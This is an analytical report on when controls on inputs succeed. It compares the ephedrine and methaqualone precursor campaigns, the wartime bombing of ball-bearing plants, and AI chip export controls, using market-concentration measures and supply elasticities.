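# Supply concentration as the condition under which input controls succeed

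## The argument that controls work when few can make the input

An input control is a legal or diplomatic restriction on a material, machine or piece of knowledge needed to make a product, rather than on the product itself. Governments use these controls when the makers of a harmful product are hard to find but their suppliers are not. Drug agencies restrict the chemicals that traffickers turn into methamphetamine, exporters of nuclear equipment restrict the machinery for enriching uranium, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips most useful for artificial intelligence (AI). These controls have had mixed results. A common explanation is that they succeed only if the input comes from a few producers whom officials can identify and reach, a requirement this report calls the concentration condition.

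Comparing ephedrine with the ingredients of fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, shows the argument's appeal. Ephedrine went into asthma and diet pills, and traffickers wanted it and its close relative pseudoephedrine to make methamphetamine. Suo (2004), in *Lobbyists and loopholes*, reported that nine factories made the bulk of the world's supply of both. Fentanyl ingredients come from a far wider trade. China has the world's largest chemical industry, and according to *The Evolving Regulatory Landscape for Fentanyl*, the US State Department placed more than half of the global suppliers of these ingredients there. An official trying to cut off ephedrine can focus on nine factories, while closing one supplier of fentanyl ingredients may just send the buyer to another.

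### From sleeping pills to chips

Gene Haislip came to the argument through his work running the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) office that polices the diversion of legal drugs into the illegal trade. In the early 1980s, Colombian traffickers were pressing counterfeit Quaaludes, a sedative, from methaqualone powder that they bought abroad. Haislip traced the powder to its factories and persuaded one government after another to halt the exports. By 1984 the pills had almost disappeared from the American market. The next year he began drafting a law to monitor other chemicals used in the drug trade. He cut his list from dozens of chemicals to 14, and Congress passed a weakened version of the law in late 1988.

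In a 2005 interview with Frontline, an American public-television documentary series, Haislip said he thought methamphetamine was very well suited to input controls because it depended on relatively few chemicals, with relatively few legitimate uses. Having few legitimate uses is not quite the same as having few factories, but it makes a chemical easier to restrict and unusual orders easier to spot. This was also the shakier part of his case, since pseudoephedrine was the leading ingredient in a $3 billion American market for cold medicine, whose manufacturers lobbied hard for exemptions and got them.

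Steve Suo, a reporter at The Oregonian in Portland, made the number of factories central to the argument in his five-part series *Unnecessary Epidemic* (2004). He contrasted ephedrine with drugs made from plants. "Just about anybody can plant a poppy field", he told Frontline in 2005, whereas ephedrine came from a limited number of capital-intensive factories with specialised expertise, and officials knew where they all were. ABC News' *In the Trenches of the War on Meth* also cited the nine factories when it reported on a House bill to monitor the international trade in both chemicals.

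AI policy acquired a similar argument two decades later. Compute is the processing capacity used to train or run AI models, and at the frontier it comes from AI accelerators, chips designed for the calculations involved. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent because it is detectable, excludable (the owner of a chip can keep others off it), quantifiable and produced by a very concentrated supply chain. It uses chemical-weapons ingredients and uranium as precedents. The paper credits Tim Hwang, writing in 2018, as among the first to see the significance of compute, but later proposals cite the 2024 version of the argument.

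The argument in those proposals often resembles Suo's, with chips as the input. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that inspectors would need to watch fewer than 20 fabrication plants. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) compares chips with the dual-use goods that the main nuclear exporters control, each of which has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip supply chain have only one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) adds that the chip supply chain would be hard to copy in secret, though it concedes that China already has an emerging one.

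### The premises

Laid out so that each step can fail separately, the argument runs:

1. Few producers make the input, so officials can list them.
2. Officials can persuade or compel the listed producers, directly or through their governments, to refuse forbidden buyers.
3. Those buyers cannot replace the input soon.
4. So the supply reaching them falls, and with it their output of the harmful product.

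Even when an input has few producers, officials have to know who they are. Ephedrine had few, but in the early 1990s, when it was pouring into Mexico, Haislip's office at the DEA wrongly thought the main suppliers were China and Germany. In March 1994 a customs officer in Dallas opened some drums on a flight from Switzerland, and the resulting investigation led to India and the Czech Republic. Even a correct list of producers can go out of date. Barriers to entry, meaning the capital, skill, equipment and scale that a new producer needs, keep the list short. Suo thought these were high for ephedrine because traffickers could not put up a factory overnight, and officials would probably find it if they did. A chokepoint is a stage that most supply passes through and that few firms or governments control.

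Persuasion requires that somebody with authority over the producer cares. Suo was fairly hopeful, because legitimate companies have an interest in obeying the law. Haislip, who had spent longer at it, warned of sources in countries "where nobody's looking or where nobody cares". Export-control officials use the term foreign availability for a comparable item that the target can buy from a country outside the control. A lawfully made input can also reach a forbidden user through resale, false declaration or theft, which is called diversion. Even a factory that obeys every rule can therefore supply the illegal trade through a customer's customer.

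The argument depends mostly on the claim that buyers cannot replace the input, and a short list of producers is little evidence for that claim. Buyers can replace an input in several ways. They can use something else, and substitutability measures how well and at what cost they can do so. They can turn to outside supply, which is output from producers the control does not reach, now or after those producers have had time to expand. Or they can learn to make the input themselves, which depends on the time to replicate, meaning how long a determined outsider needs to reach useful quality and volume. Hugh McManus, a San Diego prosecutor, warned Congress about substitution in 1987, before Haislip's law existed. He said that a list of the known ingredients would leave traffickers "a lot of maneuvering room" and asked for power to add substitutes as they appeared. Congress left that power out,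 and traffickers went on to exploit the gaps.

The Allied bombing of German ball bearing factories in the Second World War isolates this step. Allied analysts judged ball bearings essential to German munitions, and a small number of factories around Schweinfurt held about half of Germany's capacity. American bombers largely destroyed those factories from August to October 1943. The Allies had identified the main producers and stopped them, without having to persuade a producer or obtain a government's consent. Yet the observed effect on German war production was near zero, as the economic historian Mark Harrison recounts in a column for VoxEU. He gives the economist Mançur Olson's explanation. German industry had been using ball bearings in many places where plain bearings would do, so it saved the remaining supply for the uses that needed it and moved labour and capital into rebuilding the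 plants elsewhere.

Olson thought cutting off supplies could work, but that it failed mainly against rich economies, which have many inessential uses to give up, and when the interruption was only partial. His example of success is German synthetic oil. After Germany lost access to the Romanian fields in August 1944, it depended wholly on its own sources, and repeated bombing had by then pushed output below consumption. The Ardennes offensive that December relied on capturing Allied fuel. The oil case differs from Schweinfurt in how easily users could economise and in how much of the supply was bombed. Schweinfurt made only half of Germany's ball bearings, and there was slack in the supply, whereas the oil plants provided nearly all the oil Germany had left, with no slack.

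### What has to be concentrated

"Concentrated supply" can describe at least four different things, and an input may be concentrated in one respect and scattered in another.

People usually count factories, but a substance made in only a few of them can have many distributors. In December 1997, when sellers of pseudoephedrine products first needed a DEA licence, more than 3,000 companies applied, according to The Oregonian's *Letter of the law becomes law enforcement by letter* (2004). Many were self-employed wholesalers who supplied mini-marts with snacks and novelties. A control at the wholesale stage therefore had to cover thousands of businesses, rather than the nine factories at the top of the trade.

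Concentration can also be measured by the number of governments with authority over the producers. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, summarizing Suo's reporting, noted that the ephedrine factories were in four countries: Germany, the Czech Republic, India and China. For diplomacy, the number of governments may matter more than the number of firms. By this measure, fentanyl ingredients look less scattered than they did at the outset, because one government has jurisdiction over more than half of the suppliers. It may be unable or unwilling to police them, but counting only firms would miss the possibility that it could.

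Know-how is the hardest of the four to count. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips. Sastry and colleagues note that developing these machines took decades and billions of dollars. A rival with money and a building would still lack what ASML's engineers and suppliers have learned. An algorithm, by contrast, is knowledge that spreads as soon as it is published and cannot be recalled.

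When an input is durable, the number of parties to monitor also changes after the sale. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, judged it considerably easier to track new AI chips at the factories than those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, similarly expect monitoring of production to stay workable, because so few companies can make the chips or their memory. But they expect the search for hidden chips to become intractable as violations require less compute.

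AI models are the extreme case. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with the file and enough compute can run the model. In Sastry and colleagues' comparison, trained models rate high on concentration, because few organisations can produce a leading one, but low on detectability and only medium on excludability. Barnett puts the weights of the top open-weight models, which anyone may download, at about one terabyte, small enough to fit on an ordinary disk drive. A buyer of ephedrine uses it up, but a holder of model weights can pass on a perfect copy and keep the original, so every customer is a potential supplier and the number of original makers soon stops mattering.

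### Stopping, delaying and raising the price

A control may stop a product, delay it or make it more expensive. People who call a control a failure often mean only that it did not stop the product.

Dealers dilute methamphetamine when it is scarce, so Suo treated a fall in purity as a rise in price, since buyers get less of the drug for the same money. His series showed two major falls in purity after restrictions on the ingredients, in 1995–96 and 1998–99. Arrests and treatment for methamphetamine use also fell, but use climbed back both times. The restrictions failed twice if the goal was to eliminate the drug, but if they caused the falls in purity, they succeeded twice in making it scarcer for a while. Haislip came to describe the work as a chase, in which closing one source delays traffickers only until they find another. Wartime blockades and bombing work similarly. Harrison (2023),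 in *Economic Warfare*, found that they act slowly against resilient economies and become powerful only eventually.

Which of these results is good enough depends on how the harm grows with quantity. If each kilogram of a drug does roughly the same damage, a control that cuts supply by two thirds does a great deal of good. But letting the remaining third through is a disaster if a single unit is enough to do the damage. Barnett is concerned with models so dangerous that one surviving copy would matter. He wants to prevent their training, because no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. The American chip controls have a more modest purpose, which Sastry and colleagues describe as slowing the technological advance of rivals. A competent Chinese chip would not by itself show that the controls had failed, since that depends on how much later it arrived than it otherwise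 would have, and at what cost.

### Choosing the cases

Almost every list of examples for the concentration condition, including the one that opened this section, suffers from hindsight. People remember a control because of how it turned out, then look for the feature that explains it. After Quaaludes vanished, people credited the small number of methaqualone factories. But Congress had separately banned domestic sales of the prescription version, which just one company made, and doctors had already begun turning to alternatives, as Frontline noted in its admiring account. It is hard to say how much Haislip's travels contributed. Broadberry and Harrison (2025), in *Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work?*, met the same difficulty across three centuries of cases, because much else was usually changing at the time.

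Another weakness of the ephedrine story is that it reached the public through a newspaper campaign. *Meth Madness*, published in the rival Portland paper Willamette Week, accused The Oregonian of manufacturing an epidemic. The accusation concerns the size of the problem and doesn't dispute the factory count, but it is a reason to prefer measurements from people with no stake in The Oregonian's series.

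A fair test therefore has to include cases where concentration and success did not occur together. Ball bearings had few producers, and the effort against them was a nearly complete tactical success, but it had no visible effect. The reverse case, where control of a dispersed input seemed to work, is easier to overlook. Haislip's 1988 law also covered the solvents used to refine cocaine, which he regarded as a much broader target than the methamphetamine chemicals. Suo reported that American exports of those solvents to Latin America had plummeted by late 1990. That drop could be a success without concentration, but American exports would also have fallen if refiners had switched to sellers in other countries, so it does not show whether less cocaine reached the market.

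Analysts also have to count the producers before they know whether a control worked. After a control fails, someone can nearly always find an uncounted supplier and claim that supply was never concentrated. If the condition could be rescued this way, it could never be proved wrong, and it would not help an official decide whether to impose the next control.

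## How to measure the strength of a chokepoint

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the sellers' percentage shares. A sole supplier scores 10,000. American merger authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800, according to the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, so a market of five equal firms (2,000) qualifies but one of six (1,667) does not. If the nine ephedrine factories were of equal size, each held 11.1 per cent of the market and the HHI was about 1,111. That is well below the threshold, yet drug officials thought the factories could be controlled because there were only nine.

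The mismatch arises because merger authorities want to know whether sellers left to themselves will compete on price, and nine firms find it hard to keep a secret agreement. Under an input control, the government coordinates the sellers by telling all nine to refuse the same buyer. If they obey, the buyer is in the same position as if a monopolist had refused to sell. The useful figure is therefore the share of supply held by producers who will obey.

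That figure depends on how the factories are grouped. The nine factories were in four countries, and if each country had a quarter of the output, the same factories would score 2,500 when grouped by country. If three of the four governments acted together, they would count as one supplier with 75 per cent of output, against 25 per cent for the fourth, and the score would be 6,250. Choosing among these scores requires a political judgement about who will cooperate, and the index does not help with that.

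The same trouble turns up in the most complete set of HHI figures for AI. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scored each layer of inputs and found concentration rising towards the physical end of the chain:

| Layer | HHI |
|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 |
| Rare-earth processing | 8,100 |
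| Gallium production | about 9,800 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 10,000 |

Packaging and rare-earth processing have the same score, 90 squared, but the 90 per cent share belongs to roughly one company in packaging and to one country in rare earths. A government that wants to stop the packaging needs authority over that company, wherever it is. Rare-earth exports can be halted by the government of the processing country, however many refiners it has, and other governments can do little about it.

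Akimitsu knows that economists distrust inferring power from concentration, but replies that each layer is a single stage for which users have no substitute, so a high score marks a real bottleneck. That may well be right for lithography, but it assumes that users cannot find substitutes, which is what a control has to test. Allied analysts made the same assumption about ball bearings. The index still provides some information. Amavilah (2026), in *Choke Points, Concentration, and Systemic Fragility*, used data on cobalt, lithium and copper to estimate that a higher HHI at the processing stage causes more volatile prices. Volatile prices are a sign of fragile supply, but a buyer can live with them, unlike a complete loss of supply.

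### The dominant-supplier formula

A standard model of a dominant firm surrounded by smaller rivals comes closer to what an official needs. Suppose a group of suppliers acts as one, because governments make it, and holds a share s of the market. The elasticity of demand, d, is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 per cent. The elasticity of outside supply, e, is the percentage by which everyone else expands output after the same rise. The group sells whatever buyers want minus whatever outsiders provide. A 1 per cent price rise therefore costs it d per cent of the market in lost demand, plus (1 − s)e per cent that outsiders take. Dividing by s turns this into a percentage of the group's own sales:

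elasticity facing the group = (d + (1 − s)e) / s

A lower value means more power, because the group loses less business when the price goes up. Equivalently, withholding a given amount raises the price more. The table sets d at 0.5, which represents buyers who do not cut back easily. Its last two columns follow from the same model and hold only for small changes.

| Group's share (s) | Outside supply elasticity (e) | Elasticity facing the group | Price rise if the group cuts sales by 10% | Part of the cut that outsiders replace |
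|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.58 | 17% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.89 | 11% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 8% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 4.0 | 2.5% | 75% |

The group loses power when outsiders expand, because their new output replaces some of what it withholds. If the group holds half the market and cuts its sales by a tenth, responsive rivals replace three quarters of the cut. If it holds 90 per cent, the same rivals replace much less, because they are growing from a small base. Gaining the last few points of share shrinks that base further, and at 99 per cent, with e still at 3, the elasticity the group faces drops to 0.54, close to the 0.5 that a complete monopoly would face.

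John Mayo and colleagues applied this model to AT&T's interstate telephone service after the break-up of the company's monopoly, when regulation ruled out measuring the elasticity directly. They estimated market demand and the rivals' supply response, combined these with AT&T's share, and concluded that the company lacked significant market power. They could infer little from AT&T's dominant share without knowing how readily its rivals could expand.

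The model omits an important feature of input controls, which usually forbid sales to one buyer and let everyone else keep buying. Suppose the group has 90 per cent of supply and the forbidden buyer needs 5 per cent. The outsiders' 10 per cent is twice what that buyer needs. It can get everything it wants by outbidding the outsiders' usual customers, who can then buy from the group, without any outsider adding capacity. A control on a small buyer can therefore fail even when the group's share of supply is high enough to severely hurt a large one.

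### When the supplier withdraws completely

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, work out what happens when a dominant country, which they call a hegemon, cuts a target off altogether. The target buys a mix of foreign versions of an input, and the hegemon controls a share ω of that mix. Once those versions are gone, the effective price of the mix rises by a factor of

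(1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily the remaining versions stand in for the missing ones. They set σ at 1.78 for financial services, which are hard to replace. On that figure, losing 80 per cent of the mix multiplies its price by about 8, losing 90 per cent by about 19, and losing 99 per cent by more than 360. For all other goods and services they set σ at 6, and the multiples are only 1.4, 1.6 and 2.5.

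Clayton and colleagues think an alternative supplier with a tenth of the market would let a small or medium-sized country withstand much of the pressure from a chokepoint, without becoming equally dependent on that supplier.

Counting the governments that control an input doesn't show how much each one's cooperation matters. Clayton and colleagues find that the United States and its allies together control over 80 or 90 per cent of the foreign financial services that many countries buy. Singapore is one of the main sources outside that coalition, and they expect that it would add considerably to the coalition's power if it joined. If the last few points of share are worth the most, the last government to join or the first to leave affects the coalition's power more than its size suggests, and can demand a lot in return for its cooperation.

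### Substitutability

Economists estimate substitutability mainly from trade records, by observing how buyers switch sources when relative prices or tariffs change. Clayton and colleagues concede that the elasticity of substitution is notoriously hard to estimate. Their 1.78 for finance averages an estimate of 1.6 for financial services and one of 2.2 for insurance. If 90 per cent of supply is withdrawn, the price rises to about 46 times its original level with an elasticity of 1.6, but to about 7 times with an elasticity of 2.2. Any single number for the strength of a chokepoint therefore probably depends on a choice of elasticity.

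Trade records also use broad categories, which can hide concentration in a single input. China's share of all manufactured goods, for instance, is much smaller than its share of rare earths. And the records cover ordinary times, when the buyers who switch suppliers are the ones who find it easy. A control forces the others to switch too, so past switching probably overstates how easily they can do it.

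Natural disasters give better evidence because they remove a supplier without warning. Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), cited by Akimitsu, found that when disasters hit suppliers, their customers suffered large losses, mostly where the input was specific and hard to replace.

Another method is to ask engineers what could replace the input. They may be too pessimistic, as people were about ball bearings, because nobody looks hard for substitutes while the original is cheap. They may also be too optimistic and name a substitute that no one has approved for use. *Geoeconomic Stress and European Defence Readiness* (2026) treats this approval, known as qualification, as deciding whether a nominal substitute is usable in time. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that a buyer with equivalent chips may still have to rewrite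 its software and retrain its engineers.

An input's price is a poor guide to the strength of a chokepoint. Akimitsu notes that most upstream inputs make up a small part of the final product's cost, so the danger is losing the input, and a higher price hardly matters. If an input makes up 1 per cent of the cost, tripling its price adds only 2 per cent to the total. Buyers will then barely cut back, so d is low and the group is powerful. But the same buyers can afford to pay a smuggler three times the market price.

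### Barriers to entry

The usual evidence on barriers to entry is the cost of recent plants, the smallest profitable plant size, and the record of who entered when prices were last high. For minerals, Akimitsu also compares reserves with refining, and finds that concentration is lowest in reserves and highest in refining for every mineral with reported reserves. Gallium has no reported reserves because it is a trace by-product of aluminium ores, which are common. Newcomers to these markets mainly lack processing plants, which a government with money can build.

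Estimates of this kind overstate the barrier to entry when they assume that a newcomer has to make a profit. A government afraid of being cut off may pay for a plant that no investor would fund. In the model of Clayton and colleagues, countries subsidise inefficient home alternatives because they expect coercion. The barrier is then lowest for the buyer with the most reason to build its own plant, and using the control gives it that reason. Estimates can also understate the barrier when they count only the cost of the plant, because the plant's own suppliers may be just as hard to match. The lithography company ASML, for example, relies on a network of specialised optical, laser and mechanical firms.

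### Time to replicate

The data on time are the most limited. Analysts have data on how long earlier plants took to build and how long customers took to approve earlier suppliers. They also have expert forecasts, but these tend to differ between experts.

Estimates of how long a rival needs to catch up depend heavily on the start and end points chosen. A laboratory sample may come years before useful volumes at a tolerable failure rate, so news of a first success makes a rival look closer than it is. Counting the years that the original inventor needed overstates the time, because a follower already knows that it can be done and can sometimes hire people who have done it.

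The appropriate outside supply elasticity also depends on how long the control has been in place. In the first month, outsiders can only run their existing plants harder, and e might be 0.2. After several years of building new plants, e might be 3. Two rows of the earlier table with the same share can therefore describe one chokepoint at two dates. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) distinguishes short-, medium- and long-run effects for this reason. The measure used by Clayton and colleagues is a medium-run measure. It assumes buyers can fully rearrange their purchases but does not account for the time new plants take to build, which Clayton and colleagues leave to future work. It will tend to understate the first shock and may overstate the hegemon's remaining power a decade later.

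### Stockpiles, resale and copying

Stockpiles shorten the period in which a control hurts. A buyer with 12 months' supply, facing 30 months until a replacement arrives, has a gap of 18 months. If it can halve its use, the stock lasts 24 months and the gap shrinks to six. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* lists inventories beside market share, switching costs, qualification periods and construction time as determinants of chokepoint power. Inventories are hard to measure because a firm or government expecting a control has good reason to hide them. Import figures can reveal unusual buying, but a surge may equally reflect a boom in demand. If officials debate a control in public for a year, the target also has that year to stock up.

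Officials need to watch the yearly flow of an input that buyers use up. If the input is durable, they also have to count the units already sold, because these can be resold. If lawful customers hold 100 machines and 5 per cent of them reach the forbidden buyer, that buyer has five machines that no producer chose to sell to it. The number of units made limits resale, but there is no such limit on copying an input such as model weights, so the original producer's share of supply is no longer a useful measure.

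### Where the published frameworks disagree

Farrell and Newman (2019) set out the best-known framework in *Weaponised interdependence*. They argue that global networks tend to develop hubs, and that states with authority over a hub can use it in two ways. These states can gather information from what passes through the hub, which the article calls the panopticon effect, or cut others off, which it calls the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, describes the result as a bargaining advantage that comes from one's position in a network.

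Farrell and Newman add a legal condition to the economists' formulas. A state needs domestic institutions that let it give orders to the hub. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies had the authority and the institutions to both gather information and cut other states off, "so long as they agree". On the internet, the United States could oblige the central companies to hand over information, but it had no institutions for demanding that they cut other states off. A market-share calculation would have missed this limit, because the companies were just as central with or without such institutions.

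They also expect the imbalances to last. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose account of globalisation they dispute, expected them to shrink as others filled the gaps in the network. Clayton and colleagues take a position between the two. Economies of scale make rivals to the hegemon's system poor substitutes, but each use of power gives others a reason to build one. A hegemon can even gain by committing itself to use less pressure. This is probably the disagreement that matters most for input controls, and resolving it will take more than theory.

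A second dispute is over what to count as the target's loss. Clayton and colleagues measure power as the profit that a target would lose without the hegemon's inputs, which is the most it would concede to keep them. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) uses a model of the world trade network and finds that power mostly follows economic size, because the same lost dollars are a smaller fraction of a larger economy. Both measures suit a government that wants to win a concession. But an input control usually aims to deny a particular product, and it could do that completely while costing the target's economy very little, so it would look weak if judged by national losses.

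Supply-chain assessments avoid this problem by examining a product's supply chain stage by stage. A well-known example is the 2021 study of semiconductors by Khan and colleagues for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Akimitsu cites its finding that lithography and design software have stages with a single supplier. The weakness of this method is that almost any supply chain will have a sole supplier somewhere if the analyst divides it into small enough stages. The Wilson Center's *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power* sensibly reserves the word "chokepoint" for points where disruption would have effects well beyond the immediate sector.

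Stage-by-stage lists can also miss suppliers further up the supply chain. Clayton and colleagues do not count the Chinese content of Vietnam's exports. Inomata, Hisamitsu and colleagues (2026), in *Where is the chokepoint*, try to close this gap with records of transactions between firms, which can show dependence on a critical input through several layers of suppliers.

Other recent work assesses how long a chokepoint would hold in a contest between countries. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* shows that two countries can each have power over the other through different supply chains. A control may therefore provoke one in return. After the United States and China exchanged export controls in 2025, War on the Rocks compared their leverage on five dimensions: durability, replaceability, precision, feedback and sustainability. ChinaTalk's *How to Score Economic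 Security* proposes a headline figure for the share of American GDP at risk from chokepoints that adversaries control, with a target below 2 per cent. It pairs this with a measure of how quickly the country could mobilise. A single percentage is easy to present to a minister, but it combines dependencies that would last a month with others that would last ten years.

### Questions to ask of each control

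No published index combines all of this convincingly, and the elasticities are too uncertain for a combined score to mean much. It is more informative to ask the same questions of every control, using what officials could have known when they imposed it:

1. Who makes the input, which governments have authority over them, and how many of those governments have to agree?
2. What share of supply does that group hold, and how does the supply outside it compare with what the forbidden buyer needs?
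3. What could the buyer use instead, at what cost, and after how much testing?
4. How quickly could existing outsiders expand, and how long would a newcomer, including one with state money, need to reach useful quality and volume?
5. How much of the input does the buyer already hold?
6. Can lawful customers resell the input or copy it?
7. What happened to the supply, price or quality of the final product, compared with what would probably have happened anyway, and how long did the effect last?

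## Methaqualone and bulk ephedrine: drug ingredients from a few factories

Gene Haislip ran the campaigns against methaqualone and ephedrine, and a handful of factories made each chemical. The methaqualone campaign succeeded, and the drug never came back. Restrictions on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine made methamphetamine scarcer several times, but the supply recovered each time. The number of factories was small in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference.

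### The methaqualone campaign

Haislip noticed the trade because of how much methaqualone agents were seizing. He recalled to Frontline that they had just seized about 7 tons in three or four weeks, and DEA experts told him that lawful American production was about that much in a year. The pills were the Colombian counterfeits, but Colombia made no methaqualone of its own. He went there to find out who was supplying the powder, and the paperwork for seized shipments on the docks at Barranquilla pointed to Hungary.

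He took photographs, copies of the documents and an analysis of the problem to Hungary. After three days, officials there announced that they would stop the exports and recall a shipment he had not known about, which was already in Switzerland. He then traced other supplies to Germany and Austria, which shipped through Hamburg, and eventually to China. Every government he approached agreed to act.

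Frontline's *the quaalude lesson* gives a DEA estimate from 1981 that 80 to 90 per cent of the world's methaqualone went into the illegal trade. That share probably mattered as much as the number of factories. Because lawful demand was so small, a government could halt all exports without working out which customers were honest. The Colombians also could not simply outbid the lawful customers, since they had been buying most of the world's output themselves.

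Haislip gives the diplomacy all the credit, but it could only have affected the counterfeits. Americans also got Quaaludes from diverted lawful pills and from "stress clinics", where a doctor would write a prescription for about $100. Doctors' growing reluctance to prescribe the drug reduced that part of the supply, and the congressional ban ended it. President Reagan signed the ban in 1984, after the pills had nearly disappeared, so it may have done more to prevent a revival than to cause the decline. The change in prescribing began earlier, so it is harder to discount. But neither would have stopped Colombian traffickers from pressing counterfeits if they could have bought the powder.

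The traffickers may also have had less reason to persist. Haislip suspected that some of them were smuggling cocaine in much the same way, which would have let them drop Quaaludes and stay in business. The large methamphetamine producers he faced next had built their business around ephedrine.

### The 1989 law and the tablets it exempted

Haislip's chemical law took effect on 1 August 1989. It required companies to keep records of their sales of bulk ephedrine and pseudoephedrine and to notify the DEA of imports and exports, and it allowed the agency to stop suspicious shipments. Haislip said that until then traffickers had got almost all their ephedrine from American suppliers. A representative of one chemical company told him that it took telephone orders without knowing who was calling.

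The effects looked impressive. Traffickers on the West Coast tried to burgle suppliers, and according to Haislip, a kilogram of ephedrine sold on the street for almost as much as a kilogram of cocaine. DEA's *U.S. Chemical Control* reports that the number of secret laboratories the agency seized fell by 61 per cent over three years, and that reported injuries from illegally made drugs fell by almost 60 per cent. The fall in laboratory seizures is weak evidence of scarcity, since seizures would also fall if production moved into fewer, larger laboratories or out of the country.

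The law exempted finished medicines. The Proprietary Association, which represented makers of non-prescription drugs, had won the exemption after the White House arranged a meeting between the industry and the DEA. A House committee asked the head of the DEA, John Lawn, whether traffickers might get the same chemicals from pills. Suo reported that Lawn agreed they could but thought it "highly unlikely". DEA's *Methamphetamine Situation in the United States* reported that agents found ephedrine tablets at a laboratory within a month of the controls on powder.

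Nationwide Purveyors, a Pittsburgh company, shows how little the traffickers had to change. Before the law, it supplied a San Diego trafficker with 55-pound barrels of ephedrine powder. Once powder sales required records, it sent him barrels of tablets instead. The ephedrine in the tablets presumably came from the same small group of factories as the powder. Courts convicted the company, its owner and the trafficker of supplying about 4 tonnes of ephedrine to the methamphetamine trade over two years.

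The law had a similar effect on cocaine solvents. The DEA acknowledges that cocaine producers found new suppliers elsewhere when American exports fell, so the drop in exports was not by itself a success in controlling an input made in many places.

### The overseas suppliers

Mexican traffickers, above all the Amezcua brothers, got around the American controls by buying ephedrine powder in bulk abroad. Customs officers on the Californian border seized a few kilograms at a time, then 700, then 1,000. Haislip asked the German authorities to investigate, but they found nothing.

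A seizure at Dallas in March 1994 gave the DEA the documents it had been missing. An aircraft there was carrying 120 drums containing 3.4 tonnes of ephedrine bound for Mexico City. Someone had painted over the name of the company of origin, and the cargo papers described harmless goods. Haislip's law treated goods in transit through the United States as imports, so the shipment was illegal without a permit. Customs officers seized another 2.3 tonnes at the same airport four months later, and Dutch officials stopped 6.4 tonnes that October.

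Investigators traced more than 70 tonnes to the Swiss brokers behind these shipments. The DEA's report describes all of it as Czech, but Haislip remembered India as a principal source. Suo gives a higher total for the overseas network, 170 tonnes in less than two years, perhaps because it includes shipments that went through other countries.

Haislip's staff then took their evidence to the countries that made and brokered the ephedrine, as he had done for methaqualone. Within months, India, the Czech Republic and Switzerland began to tighten their export controls. *Methamphetamine Precursor Chemical Control in the 1990s* (1996) records close cooperation from those three governments but only limited cooperation from Mexico and Guatemala. Most of the ephedrine was going to Mexico, which had no chemical control law when the shipments began.

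Congress had meanwhile extended controls to ephedrine tablets. A 1993 law, which took effect in stages from April 1994 to August 1995, required sellers to register with the DEA and keep records. To get the industry's agreement, Haislip again left pseudoephedrine pills unregulated, and traffickers once more switched to the exempt product. In 1996, agents seized 422 laboratories using pseudoephedrine, up from 93 the year before.

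The DEA proposed to regulate those pills in October 1995, but Congress passed a softer version and gave distributors an extra year to register. The controls began in late 1997. Haislip complained that the year given to honest companies to adjust had also given traffickers time to do so.

### What the studies found

In *Impacts of federal ephedrine and pseudoephedrine regulations on methamphetamine-related hospital admissions* (2003), James Cunningham and Lon-Mu Liu tested whether these rules reduced harm. They tracked admissions in three western states and looked for a change when each rule began. Admissions fell sharply after the rules of 1989, 1995 and 1997, but not after a fourth rule. The falls had almost vanished within 6 to 24 months.

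The main critique came from the drug-policy researchers Peter Reuter and Jonathan Caulkins. Reuter and Caulkins (2003), in *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, reasoned that a real shortage should show up in more than hospital admissions. If ingredients become scarce, the drug should get dearer, and people should use less of it. They compared the hospital results with every other indicator they could find:

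| Indicator | After the 1989 rule | After the 1995 rule | After the 1997 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admissions in three states (Cunningham and Liu) | −35% (California only) | −48% to −71% | −38% to −61% |
| Emergency-department reports of methamphetamine, national | −40% | −31% | −33% |
| The same for five other drugs | −25% | +6% | +4% |
| Medical examiners' reports of methamphetamine, six cities | +9% | −4% | −23% |
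| The same for cocaine and heroin | −26% | 0% | −3% |
| Retail price of methamphetamine | rose for nine months | no rise | small rise for three months |
| Arrestees testing positive, five western cities | no data | fell | fell in one city |
| People entering treatment | no data | fell | no fall |
| New users | no fall | no fall | no fall |

The results for 1989 are the least convincing. That August, a Colombian trafficking organisation murdered the leading candidate for president, and the Colombian and American governments responded with an offensive against cocaine. Emergency-department reports of cocaine, heroin and marijuana all fell by about a third. Nobody has fully explained why the offensive should have affected heroin and marijuana, but whatever caused these declines may also account for some or most of the fall in methamphetamine cases. The price of methamphetamine did rise, but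 only by 14 per cent, from $219 to $250 per pure gram.

Haislip told Frontline that he judged success by deaths and injuries, and that both had dropped after 1989. But medical examiners' reports, which cover deaths, rose 9 per cent in the six cities with the most data, while those for cocaine and heroin fell, so the 1989 law met at most one of his two measures.

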